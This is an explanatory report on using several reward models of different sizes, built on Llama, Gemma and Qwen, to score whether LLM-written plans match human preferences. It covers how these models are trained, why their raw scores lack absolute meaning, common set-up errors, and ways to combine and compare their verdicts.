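# Using several reward models of different sizes to judge whether plans match human preferences

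## What is being measured, and why reward models stand in for people

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write many plans, including itineraries, meeting schedules, and instructions for working through a calculation. Developers of planning systems want to know whether people would choose these plans over the alternatives, but asking people is slow and expensive. A common substitute is a *reward model*, a language model trained on preference data (records of which of two responses someone chose) to give any new response a score that predicts how much people would like it. Some researchers score the same plans with several reward models, built on language models of different sizes and from different developers, and take higher scores to mean that the plans are closer to what people prefer.

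Suppose a researcher asks two systems to plan a three-day trip to Lisbon for a vegetarian with 600 euros to spend. The first system returns a list with a few lines per day. The second returns two pages, with tram numbers, opening hours and a running total of the costs. The researcher wants to know which plan the traveller would pick, and wants to answer the same question within a week for several hundred such tasks and a dozen versions of each system.

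### Preferred, helpful, correct

The question about the traveller's choice is easy to confuse with two others. One is whether the plan would serve the traveller well in Lisbon. The other is whether the plan is accurate, meaning that the museum is open on Mondays and the total stays under 600 euros.

Here, a *plan* is a sequence of steps towards a goal, written for a person or a software agent to carry out. *Preference alignment* is the degree to which a system's plans are the ones people would choose over alternatives. People choose by reading the plans, before anyone starts to follow them. *Helpfulness* is how accurately and quickly people reach the goal when they follow the plan. A plan is *correct* if its steps, carried out as written, reach the goal without breaking any of the task's constraints.

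*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) borrows a stricter definition of a plan from research on automated planning, in which the actions, applied in the initial state, must lead to a state that satisfies the goal. Taken literally, this definition means that an incorrect plan is not a plan, so the looser sense is more useful when a plan's correctness is in doubt.

In one case from their study, the three properties did not coincide. Participants had to work out how many three-pointers a basketball player averages per game if she scores 345 points in 15 games, with 4 free throws and 5 two-pointers per game. One plan works through the totals for all the games, finds 45 three-pointers and divides by 15. The other starts from her 23 points per game, subtracts the 14 that come from free throws and two-pointers, and divides the remaining 9 by 3. Both plans are correct,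 and most people who compared them preferred the first. Yet only 30 per cent of those who followed the first plan got the answer right, while everyone who followed the second did. The study averaged about seven runs per plan, so a single case proves little, but it illustrates why the three terms should be kept distinct.

The literature sometimes uses "helpfulness" for what this report calls a kind of preference. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the report on Meta's open language models, uses the word to mean how well a response fulfils the user's request, as judged by an annotator who reads it. A "helpfulness reward model" therefore predicts what readers will judge helpful, even if nobody has followed the advice.

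### Ways of finding out

The direct way to measure preference alignment is to show people pairs of plans and ask them to choose. This takes some organising for travel plans. *TripScore* (2025), a study of travel planning, used 1,468 pairwise judgements from 203 travel specialists, about seven each. The specialists also disagree with one another. The scoring formula fitted to their judgements matches them 60.29 per cent of the time, which the study reports as roughly 82.1 per cent of the "noise-adjusted human ceiling". Dividing the first figure by the second gives a ceiling of about 73 per cent, so even an ideal predictor would miss the expert's choice in about one pair out of four.

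Measuring how helpful a plan is requires someone to carry it out. Balepur and colleagues had 126 people solve 300 maths and trivia problems using LLM-written plans, with a limit of 180 seconds per problem. Participants received either course credit or a dollar a question, and the study cost $4,000. Nobody could try both plans for the same problem, because the first attempt would give away the answer, so the researchers assigned plans at random and used a statistical model to separate the quality of a plan from the skill of the person following it. These were short problems with a single right answer. Measuring the helpfulness of the two Lisbon plans in the same way would require people to travel to Lisbon and follow them.

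A third method is the *LLM judge*, a general language model prompted to say which of two responses is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the training method of that name, attributes the interest in such judges to the cost of preference data. It reproduces a well-known prompt from MT-Bench, a chatbot evaluation, that tells the model to judge impartially, weigh qualities such as relevance, accuracy and depth, ignore the length and order of the responses, and finish with a verdict for one side or a tie. A model may still be influenced by the order despite this instruction, so Balepur and colleagues ran their judge, GPT-4o, on both orders of each pair and counted a preference only when it picked the same plan both times. This doubles the cost of using a commercial model, which is charged per use. The result is one model's verdict under one set of instructions,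 and how well it matches people's preferences has to be tested separately. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025), which compares automatic benchmarks partly on cost, still uses human evaluations from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard as its gold standard.

A reward model is cheaper still. It takes the task and one plan as input and returns a score. The researcher scores the other plan the same way and checks which score is higher. The score represents a predicted preference, not helpfulness or correctness, though it may correlate with either.

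For some tasks, a computer program can check whether an answer is correct. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (2025), which presents a search method for planning problems, covers only such tasks, including two widely used benchmarks, TravelPlanner and Natural Plan. A checking program can reject an itinerary that breaks a stated constraint, but it cannot determine which of two valid itineraries a traveller would prefer. A reward model can estimate that preference.

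### The appeal of reward models, with some qualifications

Reward models are cheaper to use than human raters. A model with a few billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) runs on a single graphics card and can score ten thousand plans in an afternoon. The results are also repeatable. The same weights and text give the same score, up to rounding, whereas a second panel of raters would give somewhat different answers from the first. Many reward models are also open, so another laboratory can download the model and check the result. This may not be possible with a commercial judge, which the vendor may alter or withdraw.

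The remaining attraction of reward models is that they learn from human choices, so their scores are at least meant to measure human preference. Some rely on human choices more than others. Touvron and colleagues collected over a million comparisons, in which annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and marked how strongly they preferred their choice. Many public reward models also learn from AI-generated data. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), InternLM2-7B-Reward learned from more than 2.4 million pairs, some annotated by people and some synthesised by AI, while the training data for a 70-billion-parameter model from INF Tech include GPT-4o's labels for how much better the chosen response is. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) links the growing use of AI-generated preferences to the high cost of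 human ones. A score meant to predict what people like may therefore partly predict another language model's estimate of what they like.

Developers want one reward model to score poems, code, refusals and recipes. In *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that evaluation metrics for particular tasks do much the same job, often better, and that the two research communities barely read each other's work. He tested CometKiwi, a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters, on the hard translation pairs of a benchmark for reward models. On translations from English into Chinese, it matched the human ratings in 86 per cent of pairs, against 80 per cent for the much larger GPT-4o. On translations into English, it did clearly worse than GPT-4o. Still, the English-to-Chinese result gives some reason to doubt that a general reward model is the best available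 way to judge plans. The *TripScore* formula is a specialised alternative that first checks format and common-sense constraints, so that an invalid itinerary cannot earn a reward by being attractive.

### From training signal to yardstick

Reward models began as tools for training. Gehrmann recounts that before them, researchers trained translation and summarisation systems to maximise evaluation metrics, chiefly BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words that a text shares with a reference text. The systems learned to produce clumsy text with high scores. Christiano and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, for games and robotics. In this method, people compare examples of behaviour, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the system under training learns to maximise the reward model's scores. By 2020 Stiennon and colleagues had applied the method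 to summaries.

Once a team has a reward model for training, reporting its scores as a result takes almost no extra work. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023), a survey of what developers align language models with, lists "reward model scoring" as a standard way to evaluate alignment with human preferences, alongside benchmarks and human raters. The usual statistic is the average reward over all the test samples. According to the survey, many studies find that this average rises throughout the alignment process, which is expected because the process maximises reward. If the same reward model, or one trained on the same data, is used for both training and evaluation, a rising average shows that the optimisation worked. It doesn't show whether people like the results any better, which is what the experiment was supposed to find out.

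Touvron and colleagues checked more carefully than most whether their reward models could stand in for people. They trained their chat model in five rounds of human feedback, and in each round they first chose among candidate models by their scores from the latest reward models, "to save costs and increase iteration speed". They later validated major versions with human evaluations. To test the reward models themselves, they had three annotators rate answers on a seven-point scale, and found that the reward scores were well calibrated overall with the ratings. They also cited Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. To guard against this, they added a more general reward model, trained on a variety of open datasets, and watched for scores from their own reward models rising while the general model's did not. They saw no such divergence,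 and thought their iterative model updates might be helping to prevent it.

The Llama 2 team's comparisons with ChatGPT show how much results can depend on the judge. According to the team's own reward models, Llama 2-Chat was ahead on both helpfulness and safety after the third round of training. The team conceded that these models might favour the system they had helped to train, and also used GPT-4 as a judge. Llama 2-Chat's lead was then smaller, though the latest version still won more than 60 per cent of the time. In a human evaluation with about 4,000 prompts and three raters per prompt, the largest Llama 2-Chat model had 36 per cent wins, 31.5 per cent ties and 32.5 per cent losses, or a win rate of about 53 per cent excluding ties. The prompts were different, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but the lead was smaller when the judge was less closely tied to the training process.

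### Three reward models instead of one

The second reward model in Llama 2 was a check on the first. More recent work on planning extends this by reporting scores from several reward models side by side, treating none as the main one. *Constrained human preference alignment for natural language planning with LLMs* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2025), a two-page conference paper, is a published example. It proposes a method that generates a population of candidate plans, scores them step by step with its own reward model, and has an LLM rewrite the parts that score badly or violate constraints. The paper compares this method with seven others on TravelPlanner and on the trip and meeting tasks of Natural Plan. For "human preference alignment", it reports scores from three other reward models, Llama-8B-RM, Gemma2-2B-RM and Qwen2.5-7B-RM, named after their underlying language models.

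Zhou and colleagues do not explain why they chose three reward models, but using three keeps any single model's quirks from deciding the result. The underlying language models come from different developers (Meta, Google and Alibaba) and range from 2 to 8 billion parameters, so a finding that holds on all of them is less likely to be specific to one family or size. However, because each size comes from a different family, a disagreement between the Gemma and Llama models could be due to either size or family.

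The table gives their scores and the success rate on TravelPlanner. 1-Pass is a single attempt at the plan. The other baselines either use more computation for sampling, reasoning or revision, or use a different model.

| Method | TravelPlanner success (%) | Llama-8B-RM | Gemma2-2B-RM | Qwen2.5-7B-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Pass | 3.56 | 86.17 | 82.36 | 82.58 |
| GPT-0 1-Pass | 9.44 | 85.88 | 81.49 | 83.92 |
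| Best-of-N | 55.28 | 86.87 | 81.57 | 84.22 |
| Sequential-Revision+ | 80.52 | 87.30 | 82.93 | 80.85 |
| Chain-of-Thought | 45.72 | 86.19 | 82.38 | 83.00 |
| Tree-of-Thought | 49.76 | 85.43 | 83.93 | 84.59 |
| EvoAgent | 75.70 | 86.62 | 82.61 | 83.28 |
| Zhou and colleagues' method | 84.31 | 89.03 | 86.44 | 86.15 |

The new method ranks first under all three reward models, by between 1.6 and 2.5 points over the best competitor, but the models disagree about the order of the baselines. Sequential-Revision+ is second under the Llama model and last under the Qwen model, while Tree-of-Thought is last under the Llama model and second under the other two. A researcher who used only one reward model would therefore have reached a conclusion about which baseline people like best that depended on the model chosen. The new method also selects its plans by a learned preference score, so one would expect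 other preference models to score it favorably.

A two-point lead is hard to interpret because Zhou and colleagues give neither the scale of the scores nor any measure of their uncertainty. They also don't identify the exact reward models. For at least two of the base models, there are public reward models that could be the ones they used. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) lists GRM-gemma2-2B-rewardmodel-ft and two versions of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B among the older models that it compares with its own. But anyone repeating the measurement would have to guess which models to use, which removes much of the advantage of open models.

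The reward model scores in the table vary surprisingly little with success rate. Single-attempt plans succeed on TravelPlanner 3.56 per cent of the time and EvoAgent's plans 75.70 per cent of the time, and the gap is also wide on both Natural Plan tasks. Yet every reward model scores the two methods less than one point apart. Perhaps people who read itineraries care that little whether the constraints hold, or perhaps they would care a good deal and the reward models fail to detect the violations. Zhou and colleagues report no human judgements of the plans, so we cannot tell which explanation is right.

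## How a reward model turns a plan into a number

A reward model computes its score in one pass of the text through a language model. It has no separate part that adds up a budget or looks up opening hours, so a broken constraint lowers the score only if training has made the model sensitive to it. The two Lisbon plans can illustrate the steps.

### From text to score

The researcher's code first puts the task and the plan into a *chat template*, a fixed layout that marks where each turn in a conversation starts and ends. The traveller's request becomes the user's message and the plan becomes the assistant's reply. The code then splits the result into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.

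The base model turns each token into a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B) that depends on that token and on all the tokens before it, but not on those that follow. Only the hidden state of the last token can therefore reflect the whole plan. When a language model writes text, its final layer uses this list to predict the next token. A reward model has a different final layer, the *reward head*, which multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight and adds up the results:

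r = w · h + b

Here h is the last token's hidden state, w holds the weights, b is a constant, and r is the score. The sample code in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* computes this score by finding the last token that isn't padding (filler that evens out the lengths of texts processed together), taking its hidden state and applying a linear layer with a single output.

This design relies heavily on the last token. Miao, Liang and Du (2026), in *AdaJudge*, argue that it works well when the evidence comes at the end, as with a wrong final answer, but can miss earlier flaws. That would matter for plans, since a visit to a closed museum is more likely to fall on day two than in the last line. The obvious alternative is to average the hidden states of all the tokens, but this can dilute a single serious flaw. The concern about the last token is reasonable, but it had no consistent disadvantage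 when Miao and colleagues compared the two methods on a benchmark of chat, maths, code and safety questions. It did better than the average with one base model, worse with another, and equally well with a third.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The weights come from training on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, notes that the marks may come from people, from a known correct answer or from another language model. The pairs don't include target scores, so developers need an assumption about how scores relate to choices. Most use the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

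The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a positive strength p and assumes that people prefer A to B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r, so that the score r can be any number, and dividing top and bottom by e^r(A) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Suppose the two-page Lisbon plan scores 2.1 and the short list scores 1.3. The *margin* is the difference between the scores that one reward model gives to two plans for the same task, in this case 0.8. Since e^−0.8 is about 0.45, the model predicts that a person would pick the longer plan with probability 1 / 1.45, or about 0.69. A margin of 0 would give a probability of 0.5, and a margin of 2 would give about 0.88.

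The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the annotator chose the longer plan, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the annotator chose the short list, it is −log 0.31, or about 1.17. Training changes the weights of the head, and usually those of the base model too, to reduce the average loss over all pairs. The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin is proportional to the probability the model gave to the rejected plan, so a pair the model gets badly wrong changes the margin more than one it already predicts well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

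The same book recommends the Bradley–Terry model for its simple loss, though the model doesn't capture every source of variation in preferences. Some travellers want a short list because they dislike detailed schedules, and others want the tram numbers. A single score per plan can represent a 69–31 split between them, but not which travellers prefer which plan. It also can't represent circular preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

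More elaborate losses haven't clearly improved on the Bradley–Terry loss. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested seven alternatives on a 27-billion-parameter model, most of them meant to widen the margin or emphasise difficult pairs, and none had a higher average benchmark score. The later *Skywork-Reward-V2* models also use only the Bradley–Terry loss.

### Why a score has no absolute meaning

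Only the difference between two scores enters the loss. Suppose we add a constant c to the score of every plan for a given task. Then

(r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B)

The Lisbon scores could be 102.1 and 101.3, and the predicted probability would still be 0.69. The constant added to both scores can differ from task to task without affecting the loss, because both responses in a training pair answer the same prompt. A trained model ends up with some constant for each task, but the comparisons provide no evidence about what it should be.

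Scores of 2.1 for a Lisbon itinerary and 0.4 for a meeting schedule therefore do not show that the itinerary is better, and a negative score does not mean that a plan is bad. A system's average score also depends on the mix of tasks. Two systems' averages are safer to compare if the same reward model scores both on the same tasks, because the offsets cancel when one average is subtracted from the other, leaving the average margin.

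Scores from different reward models are hard to compare because they can differ in scale. A margin of 0.8 should mean a probability of 0.69 in every model trained with the plain loss, but in practice the size of the margins varies with the data and the training. One alternative loss that Liu and colleagues tried divides the margin by a constant, the temperature, before applying the sigmoid. With a temperature of 2, the same probability would require twice the margin. This version scored 93.7 on the benchmark, against 93.8 for the plain loss, so two models can rank responses about equally well even when their scores are on different scales.

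Raw scores can also be far apart. The sample code from one model card (a documentation page) on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, gives two responses scores of 2.33 and 12.44. If these are Bradley–Terry scores, they imply odds of almost 25,000 to 1 in favour of the second response. But in Zhou and colleagues' table, every average for all three reward models is between 80 and 90. Nothing in the loss would make three separately trained models score in the same range, so the scores in the table were probably rescaled.

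All this applies to reward models trained on comparisons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) contrasts them with regression-style reward models, which learn to predict the ratings that annotators gave to individual responses, so their scores have the zero and unit of the rating scale. The study's best model combined both approaches, so one can't always tell from a score which kind it is.

Scores from a reward model trained on absolute ratings may also need correcting. Liu and colleagues used one such model, ArmoRM, to select training pairs, and noticed that it often rated the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model above those of two 70-billion-parameter ones. They attributed this to a bias in ArmoRM and corrected it by hand, subtracting 0.1 from all the scores in one group and 0.05 from those in another, without searching for the best values.

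### What a name like "Llama-8B" leaves out

Names such as "Llama-8B" and "Gemma2-2B" identify the base model a reward model was trained from, but not the preferences it learned. Liu and colleagues trained the same Llama-3.1-8B on three collections of about 700,000, 378,000 and 80,000 preference pairs. The resulting reward models' average accuracy on one benchmark ranged from 86.9 to 92.5 per cent, yet any of them could appear in a table as "Llama-8B-RM". The base model also matters, so *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) trains different base models on the same data.

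The model trained on the smallest collection is Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a plausible candidate for Zhou and colleagues' Llama column. Liu and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, replaced its final layer with a reward head with random weights, and trained it for two passes through the data with the plain Bradley–Terry loss. The data came from seven public datasets and contained 81,973 pairs:

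| Source of the pairs | Pairs | Who or what decided the label |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four datasets) | 59,539 | ArmoRM |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | People |

Almost three quarters of the labels therefore came from another reward model, and 17 per cent came from people. Arguably, only the HelpSteer2 pairs, 9 per cent of the total, contain human judgements relevant to plans, because in them people rated the helpfulness of ordinary answers. The other human-labelled pairs, from WildGuardMix, teach the model to prefer refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, which has little to do with choosing between itineraries. The Magpie pairs are entirely synthetic: a Llama model wrote the prompts and the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring of five answers became the chosen and rejected responses.

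Plans make up a small part of this data. The Magpie datasets label their prompts by category, and 2,185 of the selected pairs (3.7 per cent) are labelled as planning, compared with about half as maths. This model's score for an itinerary therefore relies mostly on what it learned from other kinds of text.

The version also matters because the training data changed. The maintainers of RewardBench, the benchmark on which the model ranked near the top, told Liu and colleagues that about 5,000 of the Magpie prompts might overlap with the benchmark's test questions. According to Skywork's model card, the training data for the current version, v0.2, leaves out 4,957 of the original pairs. Retraining without the overlapping pairs raised the benchmark average slightly, from 92.5 to 93.1. If the first version had benefited from seeing the test, the average would be expected to fall.

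GRM-Gemma2-2B was trained in two stages, according to the Hugging Face model cards for the first-stage and final models. The developers first trained gemma-2-2b-it, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, on a public mixture of preference datasets. They then trained it further on Skywork's v0.2 pairs. This model and Skywork's reward model have different base models but share some training data, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a plan matches human preferences than if they had been trained on separate data.

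"GRM" stands for "generalizable reward model", a method that Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, designed for prompts and responses unlike those in the training data. A new reward head starts with random weights. Early in training, its errors therefore push the base model's hidden states in directions that have little to do with preferences, and this can damage useful features that the base model learned from ordinary text. Yang and colleagues keep the original text-generating layer next to the reward head, with both using the same hidden states, and train with a combined loss:

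total loss = (1 − α) × reward loss + α × text-generation loss

The reward loss is the Bradley–Terry loss from above, and α sets the balance between it and the text-generation loss. In the simplest version, which was also the most stable in the paper's tests, the text-generation loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the chosen response. The hidden states therefore have to stay good enough for generating text while they become better at separating chosen from rejected responses. The text-generating layer is not used to compute the score.

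Yang and colleagues found that freezing the hidden states, which protects them completely, gave the least accurate reward models. With their own method, accuracy on familiar data was about one percentage point higher than with ordinary training. On HHH-Alignment, whose comparisons come from outside the training data, it was 79.8 per cent, compared with 73.4 per cent for ordinary training. This is encouraging for scoring plans, which are also unusual inputs. But the 2-billion-parameter model in these experiments was the first-generation Gemma, not Gemma 2, and the tests used chat responses, not plans.

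There is no equally obvious candidate for Qwen2.5-7B. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), by the base model's developers, evaluates a reward model with 72 billion parameters. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes another of that size, built on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and trained with the Bradley–Terry loss for one pass over human preference pairs. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is documented and the right size, but it writes out an evaluation before it gives a preference, so it doesn't produce scores in the way described so far. Zhou and colleagues may have trained their own. That isn't difficult, because the recipe in *A Systematic Analysis* needs one pass through a public dataset and a validation set for choosing the best saved version.

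The term "reward model" covers models trained to predict different things. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes preference models from outcome reward models, which learn to predict whether a response will end in a correct answer, and from process reward models, which learn to score each step of the reasoning. The latter two can use nearly the same architecture as a preference model, but their training labels mark correctness, so a high score predicts correctness rather than human preference.

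### Models that write before they judge

The models described so far are *scalar* reward models: text goes in and a number comes out, with no explanation. A *generative* reward model first writes an assessment and then gives its score or preference. For the Lisbon plans it might write that the budget matters most, that only the longer plan adds up the costs, and that the longer plan is therefore better. It resembles the LLM judge, but its developers have trained it for the purpose on preference data. (The abbreviation GRM is a trap here, because many papers use it for generative reward models, while GRM-Gemma2-2B is a scalar one.)

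Generative models are harder to build and use than scalar ones. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trained both kinds. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct worked as a starting point for the scalar model but not for the generative one, which needed a base model that already reasoned before responding. Scoring also takes longer, since a generative model may write hundreds of tokens for each comparison. And many generative models take both plans at once and return only a preference, so a researcher can calculate a win rate but has no score for each plan to average.

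The written assessment can show why a model favours one plan, if the text reflects how the model arrived at its preference. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that it always does, so a sensible-sounding paragraph about a plan's budget doesn't prove that the budget affected the verdict. The model in the paper writes a list of criteria, decides which response is better on each one, and then gives an overall preference. When reinforcement learning rewarded only the overall preference and correct formatting, the model's accuracy on that preference rose from 72.8 to 74.9 per cent, but its accuracy on the individual criteria, which were supposed to justify the preference, fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. Chen and colleagues then added rewards for the intermediate judgements and supplied good lists of criteria during training, which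 raised the two figures to 76.7 and 65.8 per cent. Another language model had turned human comments into the reference answers for the criteria, so these figures are less direct evidence of human opinion than they may look.

### Faults that change the score

A reward model returns a number for almost any text, including text the researcher has prepared incorrectly. Most mistakes in preparing the text produce no error message.

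The chat template is easy to get wrong. Each family of base models has its own markers, and a Llama model treats Gemma's markers as odd pieces of text. Even with the right template, the usual code can add the beginning-of-text token twice, once with the template and again when it splits the text into tokens. Skywork removed this token from its reward models' templates for that reason. Some model cards include the scores for a sample conversation, and reproducing those scores before scoring any plans is an easy way to test the whole set-up. According to the model cards for GRM-Gemma2-2B, performance drops with quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory.

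Long plans may exceed the maximum length set in the code. If the code cuts the text after applying the template, the end marker is lost and the reward head uses the hidden state of the last token before the cut. If it cuts the plan first, the template adds the end marker to an incomplete plan, such as an itinerary that stops on the second afternoon. Either error affects only the longer plans, so it can reverse a comparison with shorter ones. Long plans that do fit are also less like the training data. The responses in Skywork's training data average 527 tokens, or roughly 400 words, and the two-page Lisbon plan would be about twice that length.

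If the input leaves out the 600-euro budget, the model cannot detect that a plan exceeds it, and may well give the higher score to the plan with the better hotel. The input should contain whatever a person would need to choose between the plans, including any timetables or prices that the planner worked from. This context should be identical for both plans, because the constant c cancels only when the two scores belong to the same prompt. If one system's log includes its instructions and the other's does not, part of the margin may come from the difference between the prompts.

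Finally, the plan may be in a format that was rare or absent in training. Planning systems often produce structured data or lists of commands for a software agent, while preference datasets consist largely of chat answers. The score for such a plan is an extrapolation, and the model's output does not indicate this. Converting all the plans to plain prose brings them closer to the training data, but it also makes the scores depend on the wording the conversion introduces. It is best to use the same conversion for every system and to check that it preserves all the steps.

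## How scores from several reward models are put side by side

A researcher who has scored every plan with three reward models usually wants to combine the scores into one answer. Separately trained models differ in both offset and scale, so the obvious method, averaging, gives a result that depends mostly on whichever model produces the largest numbers.

Margins remove the offsets, but replacing the average of the raw scores with another summary, such as the median or minimum, does not. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a study of groups of reward models used together, notes that these summaries are meaningless if each model has its own constant for the prompt. To fix this, the researchers added a small penalty during training that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. A researcher who downloads finished models can't do that, but can still use margins.

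Differences in scale remain after the subtraction, as this invented example shows. Planners A and B each write one plan for each of four tasks, and three reward models score all eight plans. The table shows A's score minus B's.

| Invented data | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Mean margin | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | +4.0 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.4 | +0.625 | 25% |
| Model 2 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.4 | +0.20 | 75% |
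| Model 3 | −1 | +2 | −3 | +1 | −0.25 | 50% |
| Majority vote | A | A | B | A | | 75% |

The twelve margins average +0.19, which favours A. The eleven margins other than the +4.0 average −0.15, so that one margin determines the winner. Model 2 hardly matters, because reversing all four of its margins would still leave A ahead.

One reward signal can also dominate when developers combine rewards for training. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports that when the researchers added two reward signals and then normalised the sum, one signal had roughly ten times as much influence on the training updates as the other, and accuracy fell. They now normalise each signal separately before adding them.

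### What each method discards

The *win rate* is the share of tasks on which one system's plan outscores the other's. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni et al., 2024), a comparison of 48 automatic judges, leaves tied tasks out of the count. A win rate doesn't depend on a model's scale, but it ignores the size of each margin. Model 1's mean favours A although A wins only one task in four, and either figure could be more informative. The win rate counts task 1 as just one loss for B, which hides something important if B's plan was a disaster but limits the error to one task if odd formatting affected the model's score.

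Within a single model, the size of the scores seems to carry information. Three of the ten best judges that Gera and colleagues tested were reward models, and all three ranked systems most accurately when the researchers took a plain average of each model's scores. Problems arise when averages from different models are added together.

A compromise is to convert each margin into a probability with the sigmoid function and average the probabilities. The +4.0 then counts as 0.98, and no margin can count as more than 1. A's averages become 0.53, 0.55 and 0.48 under the three models. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that keeping an LLM judge's preferences as probabilities gave more accurate rankings than turning them into wins and losses. It also tried counting probabilities between 0.475 and 0.525 as ties, which would make Model 2's −0.1 on task 3 a tie instead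 of a win for B. For reward models, these probabilities make sense only if the scores have not been rescaled, because rescaling takes them off the Bradley–Terry scale.

Dividing each margin by the *standard deviation* of that model's margins, a measure of their spread, puts the models on a common scale without assuming a particular one. The standard deviations are 2.25, 0.22 and 2.22, and the mean margins become +0.28, +0.93 and −0.11. Model 2 now contributes most. This is an improvement if its margins were small only because of its scale, but it amplifies noise if they were small because the model barely distinguished the plans. The result also depends on the measure of spread. Dividing by the median absolute margin instead would raise Model 1's mean to +1.14, because the +4.0 margin barely affects the median.

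Two mistakes are easy to make in this calculation. The first is to subtract the mean margin before dividing, as is usual when standardising data, which would set every model's average to zero and erase the result. The second is to standardise the scores within each task when there are only two plans. *DARC* (2026), a method for choosing among many candidate responses, subtracts each model's mean score for the prompt and divides by its standard deviation for that prompt. With only two scores, a margin of m gives a standard deviation of |m|/√2, so the standardised margin is always +1.41 or −1.41 and shows only which plan won, not by how much.

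Ranks are useful when there are more than two planners. Each model ranks all the planners, and the researcher takes the mean or median of each planner's ranks. This discards the size of the gaps between planners' scores, and the mean can also hide disagreement between models. In Zhou and colleagues' table of eight planning methods, Sequential-Revision+ ranks second, third and eighth under the three reward models, while EvoAgent ranks fourth, fourth and fifth. Both have a mean rank of 4.33, but their median ranks are 3 and 4 respectively. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a study of marketing ideas, recommends combining LLM judges by median rank or majority vote and also reporting how much the judges vary.

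A majority vote counts how many models prefer each plan for a task. In the example, A wins three of the four tasks, but the twelve individual votes split evenly, six for each planner, because A wins its three tasks by two votes to one and B wins task 3 unanimously. Reporting the split on each task shows how close each vote was. A majority vote also needs a rule for ties. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) let a judge with a tied verdict abstain, and called the result a tie if the remaining votes were equal.

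Majority voting also gives each model the same weight, regardless of how reliable it is. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* warns that equal weights can bias a leaderboard when judges differ in reliability, and that more data can then make the wrong answer look more certain. It proposes estimating each judge's reliability together with the quality of the systems being judged.

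### Measuring agreement

*Raw agreement* is the share of tasks on which two models choose the same plan. In the example, it is 50 per cent for Models 1 and 2, 25 per cent for Models 1 and 3, and 75 per cent for Models 2 and 3. All three agree only on task 3. Two models choosing at random would agree about half the time, so these figures should be compared with that baseline.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

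κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two models chose independently, each picking A as often as it does now. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level, and negative for agreement below chance. Model 2 chooses A on 75 per cent of tasks and Model 3 on 50 per cent, so p_e = 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.5, and κ = (0.75 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.5. Kappa is 0.2 for Models 1 and 2, and −0.5 for Models 1 and 3.

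*Fleiss' kappa* applies the same formula to three or more models. The observed agreement is the share of model pairs that agree on a task, averaged over tasks. For the chance level, the researcher pools all the votes, squares A's and B's shares, and adds them. The example gives p_o = 0.5 and p_e = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so Fleiss' kappa is 0. As a group, the three models agree no more often than they would by chance, even though the majority vote looks clear.

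Kappa depends on how the researcher labels the choices. Suppose two models each prefer A on 90 per cent of tasks and agree on 85 per cent. With the labels "A" and "B", the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.82 and kappa is 0.17. With the labels "left" and "right", and A placed at random, p_e is about 0.5 and kappa about 0.7. The low value measures whether the models agree on which tasks are exceptions to their usual preference for A, while the high value measures whether they tend to choose the same plan. A report should therefore state the labels and give the raw agreement alongside kappa.

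*Kendall's tau* compares two rankings of the same systems. It is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. It can also compare rankings of many responses to one prompt, as in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), where reward models ranked 100 responses to each of 50 prompts.

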